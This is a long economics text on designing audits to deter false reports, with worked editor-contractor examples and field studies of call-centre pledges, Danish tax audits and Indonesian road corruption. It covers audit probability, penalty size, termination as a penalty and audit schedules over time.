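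Each firm can take a basic allowance without risking an audit. The regulator may audit a firm that asks for more, and the chance of an audit rises with the size of the request. An audited firm receives its full request if it told the truth and nothing if it lied. A firm that asks for more than the basic allowance and is not audited receives less than it requested, even if it told the truth.

The optimal scheme makes every lie equally unprofitable. If one false request were worse for a firm than the others, the regulator could audit that request less often or cut its allowance less without tempting any firm to lie. Suppose the basic allowance is 20 permits and the regulator would give 50 to an unaudited firm that made a particular larger request. It should audit that request 60 per cent of the time, because a false request then brings 0.4 × 50 = 20 permits on average, the same as the basic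 allowance. An honest firm in the pool prefers to be audited, like Border and Sobel's honest taxpayer, because the audit increases what it receives.

Brzustowski and Erlanson also show that the fixed staff matters less as the number of agents grows. In the limit, their problem becomes the usual one in which the principal pays for each audit.

### Whether lenders really draw lots

Few loan contracts mention a lottery, which seems awkward for a theory that recommends one, but Townsend answered that random checks are common elsewhere. Government agencies vary the timing of bank audits, companies check their internal divisions at random, and the US Internal Revenue Service was said to choose some of its audits by chance. According to the Caltech article, the tax agency ran about 50,000 completely random audits every two or three years, checking each return line by line. It used the results to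 build a secret scoring formula for selecting other returns for narrower audits. The random audits therefore helped the agency decide which other returns to check, as well as giving taxpayers a reason to be honest.

These examples don't explain why lenders behave differently. One obstacle, which Pollrich (2017) identifies in *Mediated audits*, is that outsiders find it extremely hard to tell whether a principal is following a random policy. If a lender has promised to audit 86 per cent of low reports and skips one, the borrower cannot tell whether the lender skipped it at random or to save money. It is easier to hold a lender to a promise to audit every low report, because a single omission breaks it. Snyder's model avoids the difficulty by assuming a public randomising device. A lender could imitate this by tying its audits to a published lottery draw, though both sides would still have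 to agree on which reports the draw covered.

The size of the saving may also matter. In the 100-or-20 example, random audits save 0.71 per project when the investor needs 50 and 3.57 when he needs 30. A lender whose borrowers keep little of a good year's output gains least from randomising, and might reasonably prefer a simple rule.

### Whether it is fair to treat equals differently

Two honest people can file identical reports and fare differently because of a random draw. Border told the Caltech magazine that it might not be fair for officials to "throw the dice" and pay rebates to some honest taxpayers but not to others who were just as honest. He also doubted that American lawmakers would reward people for doing what good citizens ought to do anyway. The rebates would look even stranger in practice, because in theory only certain income classes should receive them, and which ones depends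 on how incomes are distributed.

Brzustowski and Erlanson acknowledge that their permit scheme may look "blatantly unfair" at first. They reply that it can be seen as a graduated system in which firms that ask for more receive more, but only an audit can justify granting a request in full. A regulator that cannot audit every firm has to choose which ones to audit. They add that people have defended lotteries for research grants as a step towards greater fairness.

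This reply is more convincing about who faces an audit than about who receives a reward. Everyone who makes the same report has the same chance of an audit, whereas an official who chose whom to audit might favour friends. The reward is harder to justify this way, although it could compensate honest people for the time and worry of an audit. A principal who finds the reward unfair can drop it and keep the random audits. In the three-output example, dropping it raises the expected cost of audits from 2.64 to 2.86.

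## Audit probability, penalty size and what the agent can lose

In the loan examples, the repayment determined both what the entrepreneur gained by lying and what she lost if the investor caught her. Employers, insurers and tax authorities can often set the penalty separately from the sum at stake, so they can choose between frequent audits with light penalties and rare audits with severe ones.

### The deterrence condition

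Consider again the contractor who has left some quotations unchecked. If she claims to have checked them all and gets away with it, she gains *g* compared with owning up. The chance that the editor catches her is the audit probability times the detection rate, *p* × *d*. She then has to return the gain and loses a further *F*. On average, lying brings her

(1 − *pd*) × *g* − *pd* × *F*

She has no reason to lie if this is zero or less, which means that

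*p* × *d* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *F*)

With a gain of 10, a detection rate of 0.8 and a penalty of 40, the right-hand side is 10/50, or 0.2. The editor must therefore audit at least a quarter of the notes (0.2/0.8).

Sometimes the editor cannot recover the gain. If the contractor skipped the checking to enjoy a free afternoon, no audit can take the afternoon back. She then keeps *g* whatever happens, and the condition becomes

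*p* × *d* × *F* ≥ *g*

The editor now has to audit 31 per cent of the notes instead of 25 per cent.

The first version of the condition also gives the 28.6 per cent audit rate for the smaller loan, where *g* was 22.86, *F* was 57.14 and audits were always accurate.

Tax fines are often a multiple of the unpaid tax, which makes the condition even simpler. Scotchmer and Slemrod (1988), in *Randomness in Tax Enforcement*, consider a fine of *f* times the unpaid tax. Taxpayers then report truthfully if the chance of an accurate audit is 1/(1 + *f*). If the fine is three times the unpaid tax, for example, the tax authority must audit a quarter of all returns.

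### The case for rare audits and huge penalties

The idea that unlimited penalties would make almost all audits unnecessary, which Townsend noted for loans, goes back to Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, which treats law enforcement as a problem of minimising the total loss from crime:

loss = net harm from offences + cost of catching offenders + *b* × *p* × *F* × number of offences

Here *p* is the overall chance of conviction, and the last term is the cost of punishment to society. The factor *b* is about zero for fines, because someone else receives the money, and above one for prison, which hurts the prisoner and also costs the public money.

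Suppose offenders care only about the average punishment, *p* × *F*, where *p* is the chance of conviction and *F* is the size of the punishment. If the state halves *p* and doubles *F*, the average stays the same, so people commit as many offences as before. The harm and the total cost of punishment don't change, but the state spends less on catching offenders. It can repeat this step as often as it likes, so the total loss is smallest when *p* is close to zero and *F* is very high.

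An editor who handles 100 notes and pays 4 for each audit would spend 100 on audits if the penalty were 40, and 50 if it were 90. If the penalty were 9,990, she would need to audit only one note in 800.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, restate the argument for the case where an authority pays for each examination and cannot fine people more than their wealth. If the authority examines anyone, it should set the fine at that maximum, because a smaller fine would require more examinations to deter the same people. But it should not try to deter everyone. Because examinations cost money, the best expected fine in their model is less than the harm an offence does, and if examinations cost enough, the authority should examine nobody.

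Becker did not recommend this extreme policy for crime in general. He cited two studies of seven felonies across American states, in which offences usually fell more when the chance of conviction rose than when the punishment rose by the same percentage. In his model, this means offenders like risk, and the state should then choose a moderate punishment and a chance of conviction well above zero. He also showed that more harmful offences often call for both a higher chance of conviction and a harsher punishment. American figures for 1960 fitted this pattern, with higher conviction rates and longer sentences for the more serious felonies.

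The results of these studies may have an explanation other than a taste for risk. In Becker's model, offenders keep what they gained even after a conviction. If they have to give it back, people who are indifferent to risk will also respond more to audits than to penalties. If a contractor's gain and penalty are both 10, she loses 20 when the editor catches her. Doubling the penalty raises this loss to 30, an increase of half, while doubling the number of audits doubles her expected loss.

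### When the agent has little to lose

An editor cannot collect a penalty of 9,990 from a contractor who owns 40, so the lowest workable audit rate depends on how much the agent has to lose. For a gain of 10 and a detection rate of 0.8, the lowest workable rates are as follows.

| Most the agent can lose (*L*) | Lowest audit rate if she must return the gain | Lowest audit rate if she keeps the gain |
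|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.125 | 0.139 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.313 |
| 12.5 | 0.556 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.625 | None is enough |
| 2.5 | 1 | None is enough |
| 2 | None is enough | None is enough |

A contractor with only 2 to lose will lie even if the editor audits every note. One audit in five misses the lie and leaves her with 10, while the other four cost her 2 each, so lying brings her 0.4 on average. In general, when the agent has to return the gain, audits can deter her only if

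*L* ≥ *g* × (1 − *d*) / *d*

This minimum is 2.5 when audits catch 80 per cent of false notes, 10 when they catch half and 90 when they catch one in ten. A principal whose audits catch few false notes therefore needs agents with a lot to lose, however often she audits.

If a contractor has less than the minimum to lose, the editor has to change something other than the audit rate. She could make the audits more thorough, since a detection rate of 0.834 would be just enough for a contractor with 2 to lose. She could also reduce the sum that depends on the note, or ask for a deposit. A contractor with no savings may still have future commissions to lose, and then dismissal can serve as the penalty.

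Raising the penalty saves fewer and fewer audits as the penalty grows. Raising it from 10 to 40 saves 37.5 audits for every 100 notes, raising it from 40 to 90 saves another 12.5, and raising it without limit would save only the remaining 12.5. The editor therefore gets most of the possible saving if the agent can lose 40, which is four times what she stands to gain.

It also matters whether *L* applies to each report or to all of them together. Suppose the contractor sends ten false notes for a fee of 10 each, and the most she can lose beyond the fees is 40 in total. The editor audits each note with a probability of one quarter and takes back the fee only for those that fail. The contractor expects to keep 75 of the 100 in fees. She has a 94 per cent chance of failing at least one audit and paying the 40, which costs her about 38 on average. She therefore gains about 37 from lying ten times,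 even though the same audit rate would deter a single lie.

The editor would have to audit about three quarters of the notes to deter all ten lies. She could instead take back every fee if one note fails an audit. Each extra lie would then make the writer more likely to lose all the fees, so auditing a quarter of the notes would again be enough.

### Penalties that fall on honest agents

Becker's argument treats a severe penalty as a threat that costs little to make, which is easiest to accept when audits never penalize the innocent. Scotchmer and Slemrod point out that if taxable income is clear, an authority can raise fines and audit less without harming honest taxpayers, since they never pay a fine. But if the tax code is vague and two auditors would assess the same income differently, even taxpayers who report honestly cannot be sure of avoiding a fine.

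Suppose the editor audits notes of every kind, and one audit in 20 condemns a true note. A contractor who admits to three unchecked quotations might, for example, face a false accusation of hiding a fourth. Honesty now carries a risk as well, which makes lying relatively more attractive. If *a* is the false-alarm rate, the condition becomes

*p* × [*d* × (*g* + *F*) − *a* × *F*] ≥ *g*

With a penalty of 40, the expression in brackets falls from 40 to 38, and the lowest workable audit rate rises from 0.25 to 0.263. The larger effect is on honest contractors, who now lose an average of 0.263 × 0.05 × 40, or about 0.53, on each true report. A contractor whose clean note wrongly fails an audit loses slightly more if she also has to return her fee.

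Raising the penalty to 90 increases this loss only to 0.60, because the editor audits half as many notes. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what an audit costs. Suppose the penalty benefits nobody, as when a contractor loses work that goes to someone no better. The total cost of each honest report is then *p* × (*c* + *a* × *F*), and with the lowest workable audit rate this falls as the penalty rises only if

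*c* > *a* × *d* × *g* / (*d* − *a*)

In this example, the right-hand side is 0.53. If an audit costs more than that, the editor should use the largest penalty she can. If it costs less, she should audit every note and use the smallest penalty that works, which is about 2.7. Duncan and Nolan find that cheap but fallible audits favour small penalties and frequent checks because of a similar trade-off.

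Unlike lost work, fines go to the editor, who could return the money to contractors through higher fees. False alarms would then cost contractors nothing on average, but contractors would still bear a risk, so their attitudes to risk would matter.

Becker thought the case for rare and severe punishment is even stronger if offenders dislike risk, because a small chance of a large loss frightens them more than its average cost would suggest. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell objected in 1979 that the fear itself harms people who may have to pay. Both effects appear if the contractor has savings of 100 and values money by its square root, a common way of representing moderate caution.

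| Penalty | Lowest audit rate if she is indifferent to risk | Lowest audit rate if she is cautious | Burden of risk on a cautious, honest contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.263 | 0.235 | 0.06 |
| 90 | 0.132 | 0.088 | 0.21 |

The last column shows how much she would pay, on top of the average fine, to avoid the risk. Caution reduces the number of audits the editor needs, as Becker expected. But raising the fine from 40 to 90 saves only about 0.15 of an audit per report and adds about 0.15 to the burden of risk, so it is worthwhile only if an audit costs more than about 1.

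If audits never made mistakes and the penalty deterred every lie, no one would ever incur the penalty, and this burden would disappear. The objection from risk is therefore much stronger when audits raise false alarms, or when some people will break the rule whatever the penalty.

### Hiding, bigger lies and reluctant judges

A severe penalty also gives liars more reason to avoid detection. Arun Malik showed in 1990 that when offenders can spend money to do so, the highest possible fine is not always the best. Suppose that once the editor announces an audit, a contractor can pay 30 to fabricate notes that always fool the editor. With a penalty of 90, an audit would otherwise cost a liar 80 on average, so the contractor pays the 30. If the editor audits one note in eight, lying now brings the contractor an average of 10 − 30/8, or 6.25.

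The cost of hiding the lie effectively caps the penalty. In this example, the editor has to audit a third of the notes, and raising the penalty above 27.5 makes no difference. She would do better to make fabrication harder, perhaps by turning up without notice.

Concealment is a weaker objection when the contractor has to pay for it before she knows whether there will be an audit. Halving the detection rate in this way would be worth 5 to her under every workable combination of penalty and audit rate in the earlier table. Severe penalties with rare audits therefore don't make such precautions more tempting than mild penalties with frequent audits.

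Another problem arises when a small lie and a serious one both carry the maximum penalty, because an agent who is going to lie anyway has no reason to stop at the small one. Economists call the incentive to choose the lesser offence marginal deterrence. Suppose the editor can audit only one note in eight, and the contractor can lose at most 40. Skipping some quotations would gain her 10, while inventing several would gain her 12 but do the editor far more damage.

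When the penalty is 40 for both skipping and inventing, skipping brings the contractor 5 on average and inventing brings her 6.8, so she invents. If the editor cuts the penalty for skipping to 20, skipping brings her 7, and she chooses skipping, the less harmful lie. But at this audit rate, a penalty of 20 deters only those who would gain less than 2.22 by skipping, whereas a penalty of 40 deters anyone who would gain less than 4.44.

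The argument for marginal deterrence applies only when the editor cannot run enough audits to deter both kinds of lie. If she could, no one would be choosing between them.

The people who have to impose a severe penalty may also refuse to. Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very harsh, which makes each conviction more expensive and can justify a milder punishment. His example is eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England, where the law prescribed death for some less serious crimes but courts seldom carried it out. An editor might likewise hesitate to ruin a contractor over one unchecked quotation.

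If she would impose a penalty of 40 every time but a penalty of 90 less than half the time, she needs fewer audits with the smaller one. This assumes that when she doesn't impose the penalty, she also lets the contractor keep the fee. Becker also mentions the fairness concern that when punishment is rare and severe, two people who commit the same offence fare very differently. A society that dislikes this has a reason to catch more offenders and punish each less.

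A principal can also reduce the number of audits by offering a lighter penalty to agents who confess. Kaplow and Shavell show that if people who confess always pay a sum equal to the average fine they would otherwise face, the same people offend as before, but the authority no longer has to examine them.

### What happened when people faced more or fewer audits

The deterrence condition assumes that agents compare what they gain from a lie with what they expect to lose by it. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) tested this assumption in *Monitoring, Motivation and Management*, at an American company that phoned people to ask for charitable donations. Employees earned more when they reported more pledges, so they could gain by inventing some. The company called back a share of the supposed donors and deducted bad pledges from the employee's bonus pay. Each call-back cost as much as the original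 call, and the head of the company wanted to know how few would be enough.

The company had 16 call centres. Over about a year, it cut the share of pledges it checked from 25 per cent to 15 and then 10. In June 1994 it cut the rate to 5 per cent at 12 centres. At the other four, it secretly checked 25 per cent but told staff about only some of the results, so that the rate appeared to be between 0 and 10 per cent. It changed these apparent rates during the 14-week experiment. Neither the callers nor their immediate supervisors knew about the experiment, but callers could infer the rate from their pay deductions.

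Nagin and colleagues counted a pledge as suspicious if, for example, the phone number was disconnected or the person denied having pledged. On average, about two of every 100 pledges that the company verified were suspicious. When the apparent rate was zero, the following week had about three more suspicious pledges per 100 than when the rate was 25 per cent. The increases at 2, 5 and 10 per cent were smaller and did not follow a steady pattern.

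At the centre where the apparent rate started at zero, the 39 employees who had answered a survey made 81 suspicious pledges in the first week and 124 in the second. Pledges that failed for innocent reasons, such as a donor's change of mind, did not rise there, so dishonesty is a more likely explanation for the increase than bad luck.

The results support the idea that people cheat more when they are less likely to face consequences, but they do not fit the condition exactly. An employee usually lost the credit for a bad pledge but was not fined. If that were the only consequence, *F* would be zero, and an employee who cared only about money would cheat unless the company checked everything. Yet the typical caller made almost no suspicious pledges, and many did not change their behavior when the checks seemed to stop. Some may have feared dismissal, which was possible for an unusually large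 number of bad pledges, and others may have been honest.

Attitudes to the company also mattered. For each suspicious pledge that went unreported in the first week, employees who viewed the company favourably made 0.89 suspicious pledges in the second week, compared with 1.60 for those who viewed it less favourably. Auditing so heavily that staff resent it might erode some of this goodwill, although the experiment did not test that.

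A much larger experiment in Denmark tested whether the threat of an audit changes what taxpayers report. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the others. The following year, it sent letters announcing a coming audit to a random selection from both halves.

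Earlier audits and the letters both led people to declare more of the income they reported themselves. Neither had this effect on income that an employer or bank had already reported to the authority, and there was almost no evasion on that income to begin with. NBER's research summary *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* attributes the low overall rate of evasion more to this outside reporting than to a moral reluctance to cheat.

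An employer's report makes detection, in the deterrence condition, almost certain without a costly audit, so an extra audit deters little. A tax authority with limited staff should therefore concentrate its audits on income that only the taxpayer reports. The experiment did not test how taxpayers would respond to larger fines, because the letters changed the chance of an audit but not the fines.

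Very frequent audits may still leave much cheating. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money, typically about $8,800 each. A village normally had about a 4 per cent chance of a government audit. Olken randomly chose areas in which every village learned, before building began, that it would certainly be audited.

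To estimate how much money went missing, he sent engineers to dig samples from the finished roads and measure the sand, rock and gravel. Other staff checked local prices and wages. He then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village claimed to have spent. He also built four short test roads to learn how much material is normally lost during construction, and the estimated level of theft depends on the adjustment for that loss.

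On average, 27.7 per cent of spending on the roads was missing in villages with the usual chance of an audit, compared with 19.2 per cent in villages that expected one. Olken's various estimates of the reduction are about eight percentage points. The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than any corrections the auditors made, since villages already audited once during construction did no better than those still waiting for their first audit.

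An audit probability of 1 therefore removed less than a third of the missing spending. Olken's evidence suggests that detection was imperfect and penalties were weak. The auditors found some problem in 90 per cent of villages, but most findings concerned procedures, such as missing receipts or improper tenders, and would not have proved theft in court. Village officials were rarely prosecuted and were more likely to face embarrassment at a public meeting where the auditors read out their findings. This resembles the lower rows of the table, where the agent has so little to lose that no audit rate is enough.

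Olken also found some evidence that larger penalties make audits more effective. The audits had their greatest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years and so had more to lose from a bad report. His estimates imply that missing spending in those villages would fall to about 6 per cent. But election dates were not random, and villages with upcoming elections may have differed in other ways.

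In the call-centre study, by contrast, employees who thought it would be hard to find an equivalent job exploited weaker checks more, although they had more to lose from dismissal. For these employees, each unreported bad pledge in the first week was associated with 1.31 suspicious pledges in the second week, compared with 0.73 for the others. Nagin and colleagues suggest that some employees may have had poor prospects because of problems with self-control, which would also make them more likely to cheat. Since the company did not vary the value of the job at random, neither result shows how a given person would respond to a larger penalty.

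A smaller field experiment did vary the penalties. In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, researchers hired students to identify euro coins, monitored some of the students and penalised mistakes. Monitoring improved the quality of the work only when the penalties were harsh. This fits the condition if the mild penalties were too small to make carelessness unprofitable.

About 10 per cent of all participants stole, with or without monitoring, but monitored students became less punctual, whether the penalties were harsh or mild. Similarly, officials in Indonesia who expected an audit gave more road-building jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors did not check.

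## Termination as the penalty and as the response to what an audit finds

When a contractor has no savings to pay a fine, the penalty is dismissal, and her continuation value replaces *L* in the deterrence condition. An editor may also dismiss a contractor because someone who has sent bad work will probably send more. Deterring lies and removing bad agents often call for audits at different times.

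### What dismissal costs the agent

A contractor who earns 30 a round and could earn 28 elsewhere loses only 2 for each round of work the editor takes away. Assume that this surplus of 2 is the same in every remaining round, and that she again stands to gain 10 from a false note. An audit exposes the note with a probability of 0.8, and the editor then takes back the 10 and dismisses her. The lowest workable audit rate is

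*p* = *g* / (*d* × (*g* + *L*))

where *L* is 2 times the number of rounds still to come.

| Rounds still to come | What dismissal costs her (*L*) | Lowest workable audit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 2 | None is enough |

The editor has to audit nearly four times as often when 10 rounds remain as when 50 do, even though the work and the temptation are the same.

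The editor can pay the contractor more so that she has more to lose. Suppose that 50 rounds always lie ahead and that auditing a note costs 4. A surplus of 2, together with the audits, costs the editor 2.45 a round. The cheapest combination is a surplus of 0.80 and an audit rate of 0.25, which costs 1.80 a round. If an audit costs 16 instead, the cheapest combination is a surplus of 1.80 and an audit rate of 0.125.

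Roger (2019), in *Dynamic contracting under soft information*, studies a similar trade-off for a chief executive whose shareholders see only the accounts she sends them. She has no wealth, so the harshest penalty they can impose when an audit exposes a false report is to end her contract without pay. She reports honestly only if she always has something to lose, so the shareholders must leave her better off than she would be elsewhere. Audits let them leave her with less, which also lets them wait longer before closing a project that has done badly but is still worth running. The best contract therefore weighs the cost of audits against the benefit of that delay.

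### When little of the relationship is left

The failure in the last row of the table can spread to earlier rounds. An editor who refuses to commission work when she expects a false note will cancel the final round and the one before it. The round before those two then becomes the last, so the contractor has nothing to lose in it. The editor cancels that round too, and by the same reasoning she eventually cancels every round back to the first.

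The problem is confined to the last few notes only if the editor finds them worth paying for even when she can't trust them. She then keeps the contractor on for those notes, and the contractor would lose the surplus from them if she terminated the contract earlier.

Tolerating a lie in the final round can make earlier lies easier to deter. If the editor never audits the final note, a contractor who expects to lie in it stands to make 12 in that round instead of 2. Dismissal one round earlier would cost her that 12, so an audit rate of 0.57 would be enough to deter her from lying in the earlier round. The table leaves out this effect because it holds the surplus fixed.

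An open-ended relationship avoids the problem because no one knows which round will be the last. If the work has a 98 per cent chance of continuing after each note, the contractor always expects 49 more rounds, and the lowest workable audit rate stays at about 0.12.

When the end date is fixed, the editor can hold back some of the pay. She might keep 0.20 from each of 50 fees and pay out the 10 after the final note if the contractor has not failed an audit. The contractor then has 10 to lose even in the last round, and an audit rate of 0.625 deters her. But the contractor has to trust the editor, who could save 10 by inventing a failed audit.

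In Roger's contract, the shareholders similarly dismiss the executive while her continuation value is still positive, and they pay her that amount when she leaves. This golden parachute is meant to keep her honest while things are going badly, even though it looks like a reward for failure. An executive who expected to leave with nothing would have nothing more to lose if an audit caught her in a lie.

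### Complements in one sense, substitutes in another

Lying costs the contractor, on average,

*p* × *d* × (*g* + *L*) − *g*

This margin is negative when she does better by lying. Raising the audit rate by ten percentage points adds 2.4 to the margin if she has 20 to lose, and 8.8 if she has 100. Giving her another 10 to lose adds 0.8 if the editor audits one note in ten, and 3.2 if the editor audits four in ten. The two instruments are complements in the economic sense, because increasing one makes an increase in the other more effective.

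If the editor never audits, the margin is −10 no matter how much future work the contractor could lose, so the right to dismiss her does not deter lying. Audits alone do not deter it either. When she has no future work to lose, an audit can only make her give back the gain, so she will lie if there is any chance that the editor misses the lie.

For a fixed amount of deterrence, however, audits and termination rights are substitutes. An editor who wants the margin to be exactly zero can audit 42 per cent of notes from a contractor with 20 to lose, or 11 per cent from one with 100 to lose. She therefore audits about 30 fewer notes in every 100 when the relationship is longer.

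An editor who knows what a false note is worth to her contractors should therefore audit the long-standing ones less. The answer is less obvious if the temptation varies and she does not know who faces which. Audits deter a contractor whose gain is below

*p* × *d* × *L* / (1 − *p* × *d*)

When contractors have 20 to lose, doubling the audit rate from 10 to 20 per cent raises the largest gain from lying that audits can deter from 1.7 to 3.8. When they have 100 to lose, it rises from 8.7 to 19. If many contractors could gain between 9 and 19 by lying, the extra audits deter more lying among those with more to lose. Once the editor has deterred everyone, further audits add no deterrence.

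Audits can also replace the dismissal of honest agents. Suppose an entrepreneur could gain 30 by falsely reporting low output, and her firm's future is worth 60 to her. An investor who cannot audit could deter her by liquidating half of the firms that report low output. All the low reports would then be honest, and he would destroy an average of 30 in future value for each one. If he can audit accurately, take back the 30 and liquidate only the liars, he needs to audit only a third of the low reports, which at 10 per audit costs 3.33 per low report.

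Piskorski and Westerfield (2016), in *Optimal dynamic contracts with moral hazard and costly monitoring*, find this kind of substitution in a long-term contract. Monitoring lets the principal tie the agent's rewards less closely to performance, which makes costly termination less likely. They also find that the best contract includes termination only if it is relatively cheap. *Costly monitoring, dynamic incentives, and default* (2015) similarly concludes that a lender pays for monitoring to avoid ending loan relationships worth continuing. Its model has two levels of bankruptcy, one that restructures the borrower's debts and one that liquidates the firm.

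Audits strengthen the threat of dismissal but make actual dismissals rarer. Audits work because the principal can dismiss the agent over what an audit finds, so fewer dismissals do not mean that the right to terminate has become less important.

Some controls do not depend on dismissal. *Monitoring in Dynamic Financial Contracts* (Fahim, Gervais and Krishna, 2023) distinguishes audits of past conduct from preventive monitoring, which makes misconduct harder but does not punish it. In their model, preventive monitoring also reduces the principal's reliance on early termination.

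An editor could, for example, ask for a photograph of the page each quotation comes from. A false note would then take more work to produce, so the contractor would gain less from sending one. If the gain fell from 10 to 7, auditing every note would deter even a contractor with one round to come. Prevention is therefore most useful towards the end of a relationship, when dismissal has lost most of its deterrent effect.

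### Stopping an agent whose work is bad

Some agents do not respond to the threat of dismissal, perhaps because they are careless or cannot do any better. The editor can still limit the harm by dismissing such a contractor as soon as an audit catches her. If every note she sends is bad, each has a chance of *p* × *d* of being the one that gives her away. The average number of notes up to and including the first catch is

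1 / (*p* × *d*)

With a detection rate of 0.8, the editor takes an average of 62.5 notes to catch such a contractor if she audits 2 per cent of them, and 6.25 if she audits 20 per cent. At the lower audit rate, she catches half of such contractors by the 43rd note, but about one in 20 is still at work after 185. At the higher rate, she catches half by the fourth note, and about one in 20 is still at work after 17.

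A contractor who sends bad work less often lasts longer but does as much damage before she is first caught. If one note in ten is bad and the editor audits 2 per cent, the contractor sends an average of 625 notes before an audit catches her, and 62.5 of them are bad.

The right to dismiss greatly increases what the editor gets from these few audits. Imagine a contractor who would send 500 notes, all of them bad. If the editor audits 2 per cent and can only correct what she finds, she corrects about eight. If she dismisses the contractor the first time she catches a bad note, about 437 of the bad notes never arrive. The benefit is smaller if the replacement comes from a pool in which one contractor in five is just as bad.

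Catching a contractor whose notes are all bad takes 1.25 audits on average, whatever the audit rate. A higher rate makes those audits happen sooner. The extra expense of a higher rate comes from auditing good contractors, whom the editor keeps checking without finding anything.

This is a reason to audit new contractors heavily and then ease off. Suppose an editor can do ten audits over a good contractor's first 50 notes. If the editor spreads them at random, a contractor whose work is always bad sends 6.25 notes on average before she is caught. If the editor audits each of the first ten notes, the average falls to 1.25.

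Under the deterrence table, the schedule should be the opposite, with few audits at the start and more towards the end. A contractor who knows that only her first ten notes can be audited can write those carefully and stop checking quotations from the eleventh on. Heavy early audits therefore catch people who cannot improve or do not know the schedule, but do little to deter people who can wait until the audits end.

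The two aims also conflict over how much the agent should have to lose. In *Dynamic Test Design* (2026), a principal wants to hire good agents and fire bad ones, but a bad agent can imitate a good one at a cost. The principal favors tests that reveal only failure when a bad agent's continuation value is low, because he then loses little by failing beyond what he was already likely to lose. A bad agent with a valuable job has more reason to imitate a good one during the test. Giving an agent more to lose can thus improve his work under observation while making it harder to tell whether he is good.

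### How much evidence should end the relationship

A failed audit is less conclusive if audits sometimes fail true notes. Suppose 20 per cent of contractors always send false notes and the rest never do, and that an audit catches 80 per cent of false notes but also fails 5 per cent of true ones. A contractor who fails one audit then has an 80 per cent chance of being one who sends false notes. If only 2 per cent of contractors send false notes, the chance falls to about 25 per cent, and an editor who dismissed everyone who failed one audit would be wrong about three times in four.

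The editor could respond to a failure by auditing the same contractor's next note. If audit errors are independent, a second failure raises the chance that the contractor is bad to about 98 per cent in the first pool and 84 per cent in the second. The extra audit costs little, since she orders it only after a failure, but it lets a bad contractor send at least one more note.

Mistaken dismissals also reduce what honest contractors have to lose. If the editor audits 20 per cent of notes with the same false-alarm rate, an honest contractor has a 1 per cent chance of losing her job each round. Over 50 rounds, this reduces her expected surplus from 100 to about 78. Because the job is less secure, it is worth less to her, which offsets some of the deterrence the editor gains from extra audits.

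In *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong 2023), the principal chooses what kind of evidence to collect as well as when to dismiss the agent. If the principal wants the agent to work hard throughout, the best monitoring produces rare but informative bad news, and the principal dismisses the agent as soon as it arrives. An editor following this approach might overlook a wrong page number but dismiss a contractor for inventing a source. Over time, the bad news becomes rarer and more precise, and turnover falls.

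### When the principal would rather keep the agent

Dismissing the contractor after an audit exposes a false note does not undo the note, and the editor loses the contractor's future work. If that work is worth 5 a round more than a replacement's and 50 rounds remain, the editor loses 250 and has the trouble of finding someone else. An editor who also thinks the contractor has learned her lesson may keep her.

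A contractor who foresees this will discount the threat. If she thinks the editor would dismiss her only one time in four, the threat to a future worth 100 amounts to an expected loss of 25. The lowest workable audit rate then rises from 0.11 to 0.36. A long relationship gives both of them more to lose, so it can weaken the threat as well as strengthen it.

A smaller penalty may work better than a harsh one that the editor hesitates to impose. A 20-round suspension would cost the contractor 40, and if it is certain to follow a failed audit, auditing a quarter of the notes is enough. The editor could also keep giving work to a second contractor, so that dismissing the first would cost her less.

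Foreign aid donors tend to keep paying even when recipients have not met the agreed conditions, according to research by Bourguignon and Gunning cited in *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2025). Economists call this the Samaritan's dilemma. Donors sometimes suspend aid instead of ending it. According to studies the paper cites, donors to Pakistan and Kenya froze funds because of rising corruption. The governments then made reforms, and the aid eventually resumed.

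Suspension can also become permanent by accident. In Achim and Knoepfle's model, a principal approves or withholds resources depending on how much she trusts the quality of an agent's work, and she can learn the true quality only by paying for an inspection. She cannot commit to inspect, or to give or withhold approval.

When the principal's trust is high, she inspects less if she expects the agent to work hard, because she has less reason to suspect that quality has fallen. When trust is low and she has stopped the funding, expecting hard work makes her more willing to inspect, because the inspection might show that she can start paying again. But the agent will work for this only if he expects an inspection, so the agent may work and the principal inspect, or both may give up. Achim and Knoepfle show that communication from the agent can help when trust is low and funding has stopped, but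 not when trust is high.

They also find that cheaper inspections can make matters worse. A principal who can inspect cheaply may do it so often that the relationship is no longer worth much to the agent, who then has less reason to work to keep it. The margin for lying doesn't include this effect if *L* is held fixed while the audit rate changes.

### How audit rates should change over time

In *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025) design a schedule of audits for a planner who cannot use money. In each round, she gives a resource, such as a day on a shared computer, to the agent who reports the highest value for it. Only each agent knows how much it values the resource. The planner can audit the winner afterwards but cannot take the resource back. If an audit shows that the winner exaggerated, she excludes that agent from all future rounds.

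An agent can gain at most 1 by exaggerating. She has no reason to do it if the audit probability, multiplied by the value of her future turns, is at least 1. If honest reports bring her an average of μ per round, then in round *t* of *T* she has about (*T* − *t*) × μ to look forward to. The planner therefore needs an audit probability of

*p* = 1 / ((*T* − *t*) × μ)

or certainty if the formula gives more than 1. The condition is the one for an agent who keeps her gain, with accurate audits and future turns as the stake.

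In an example with three laboratories, each is equally likely to value a day on the computer at anything from 0 to 1. Each gains an average of 0.25 a round by reporting honestly. Over 1,000 rounds, the audit rates are as follows.

| Rounds still to come | Audit rate for the winner |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 4% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 4 | 100% |
| Fewer than 4 | 100%, but this no longer guarantees honesty |

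The planner carries out about 27 audits in all. If she spread the same number evenly, a laboratory could gain by exaggerating in any of about the last 150 rounds. In the final rounds of the rising schedule, she audits every winner even though this may not deter them. She can exclude each laboratory only once, which limits the total damage from their lies.

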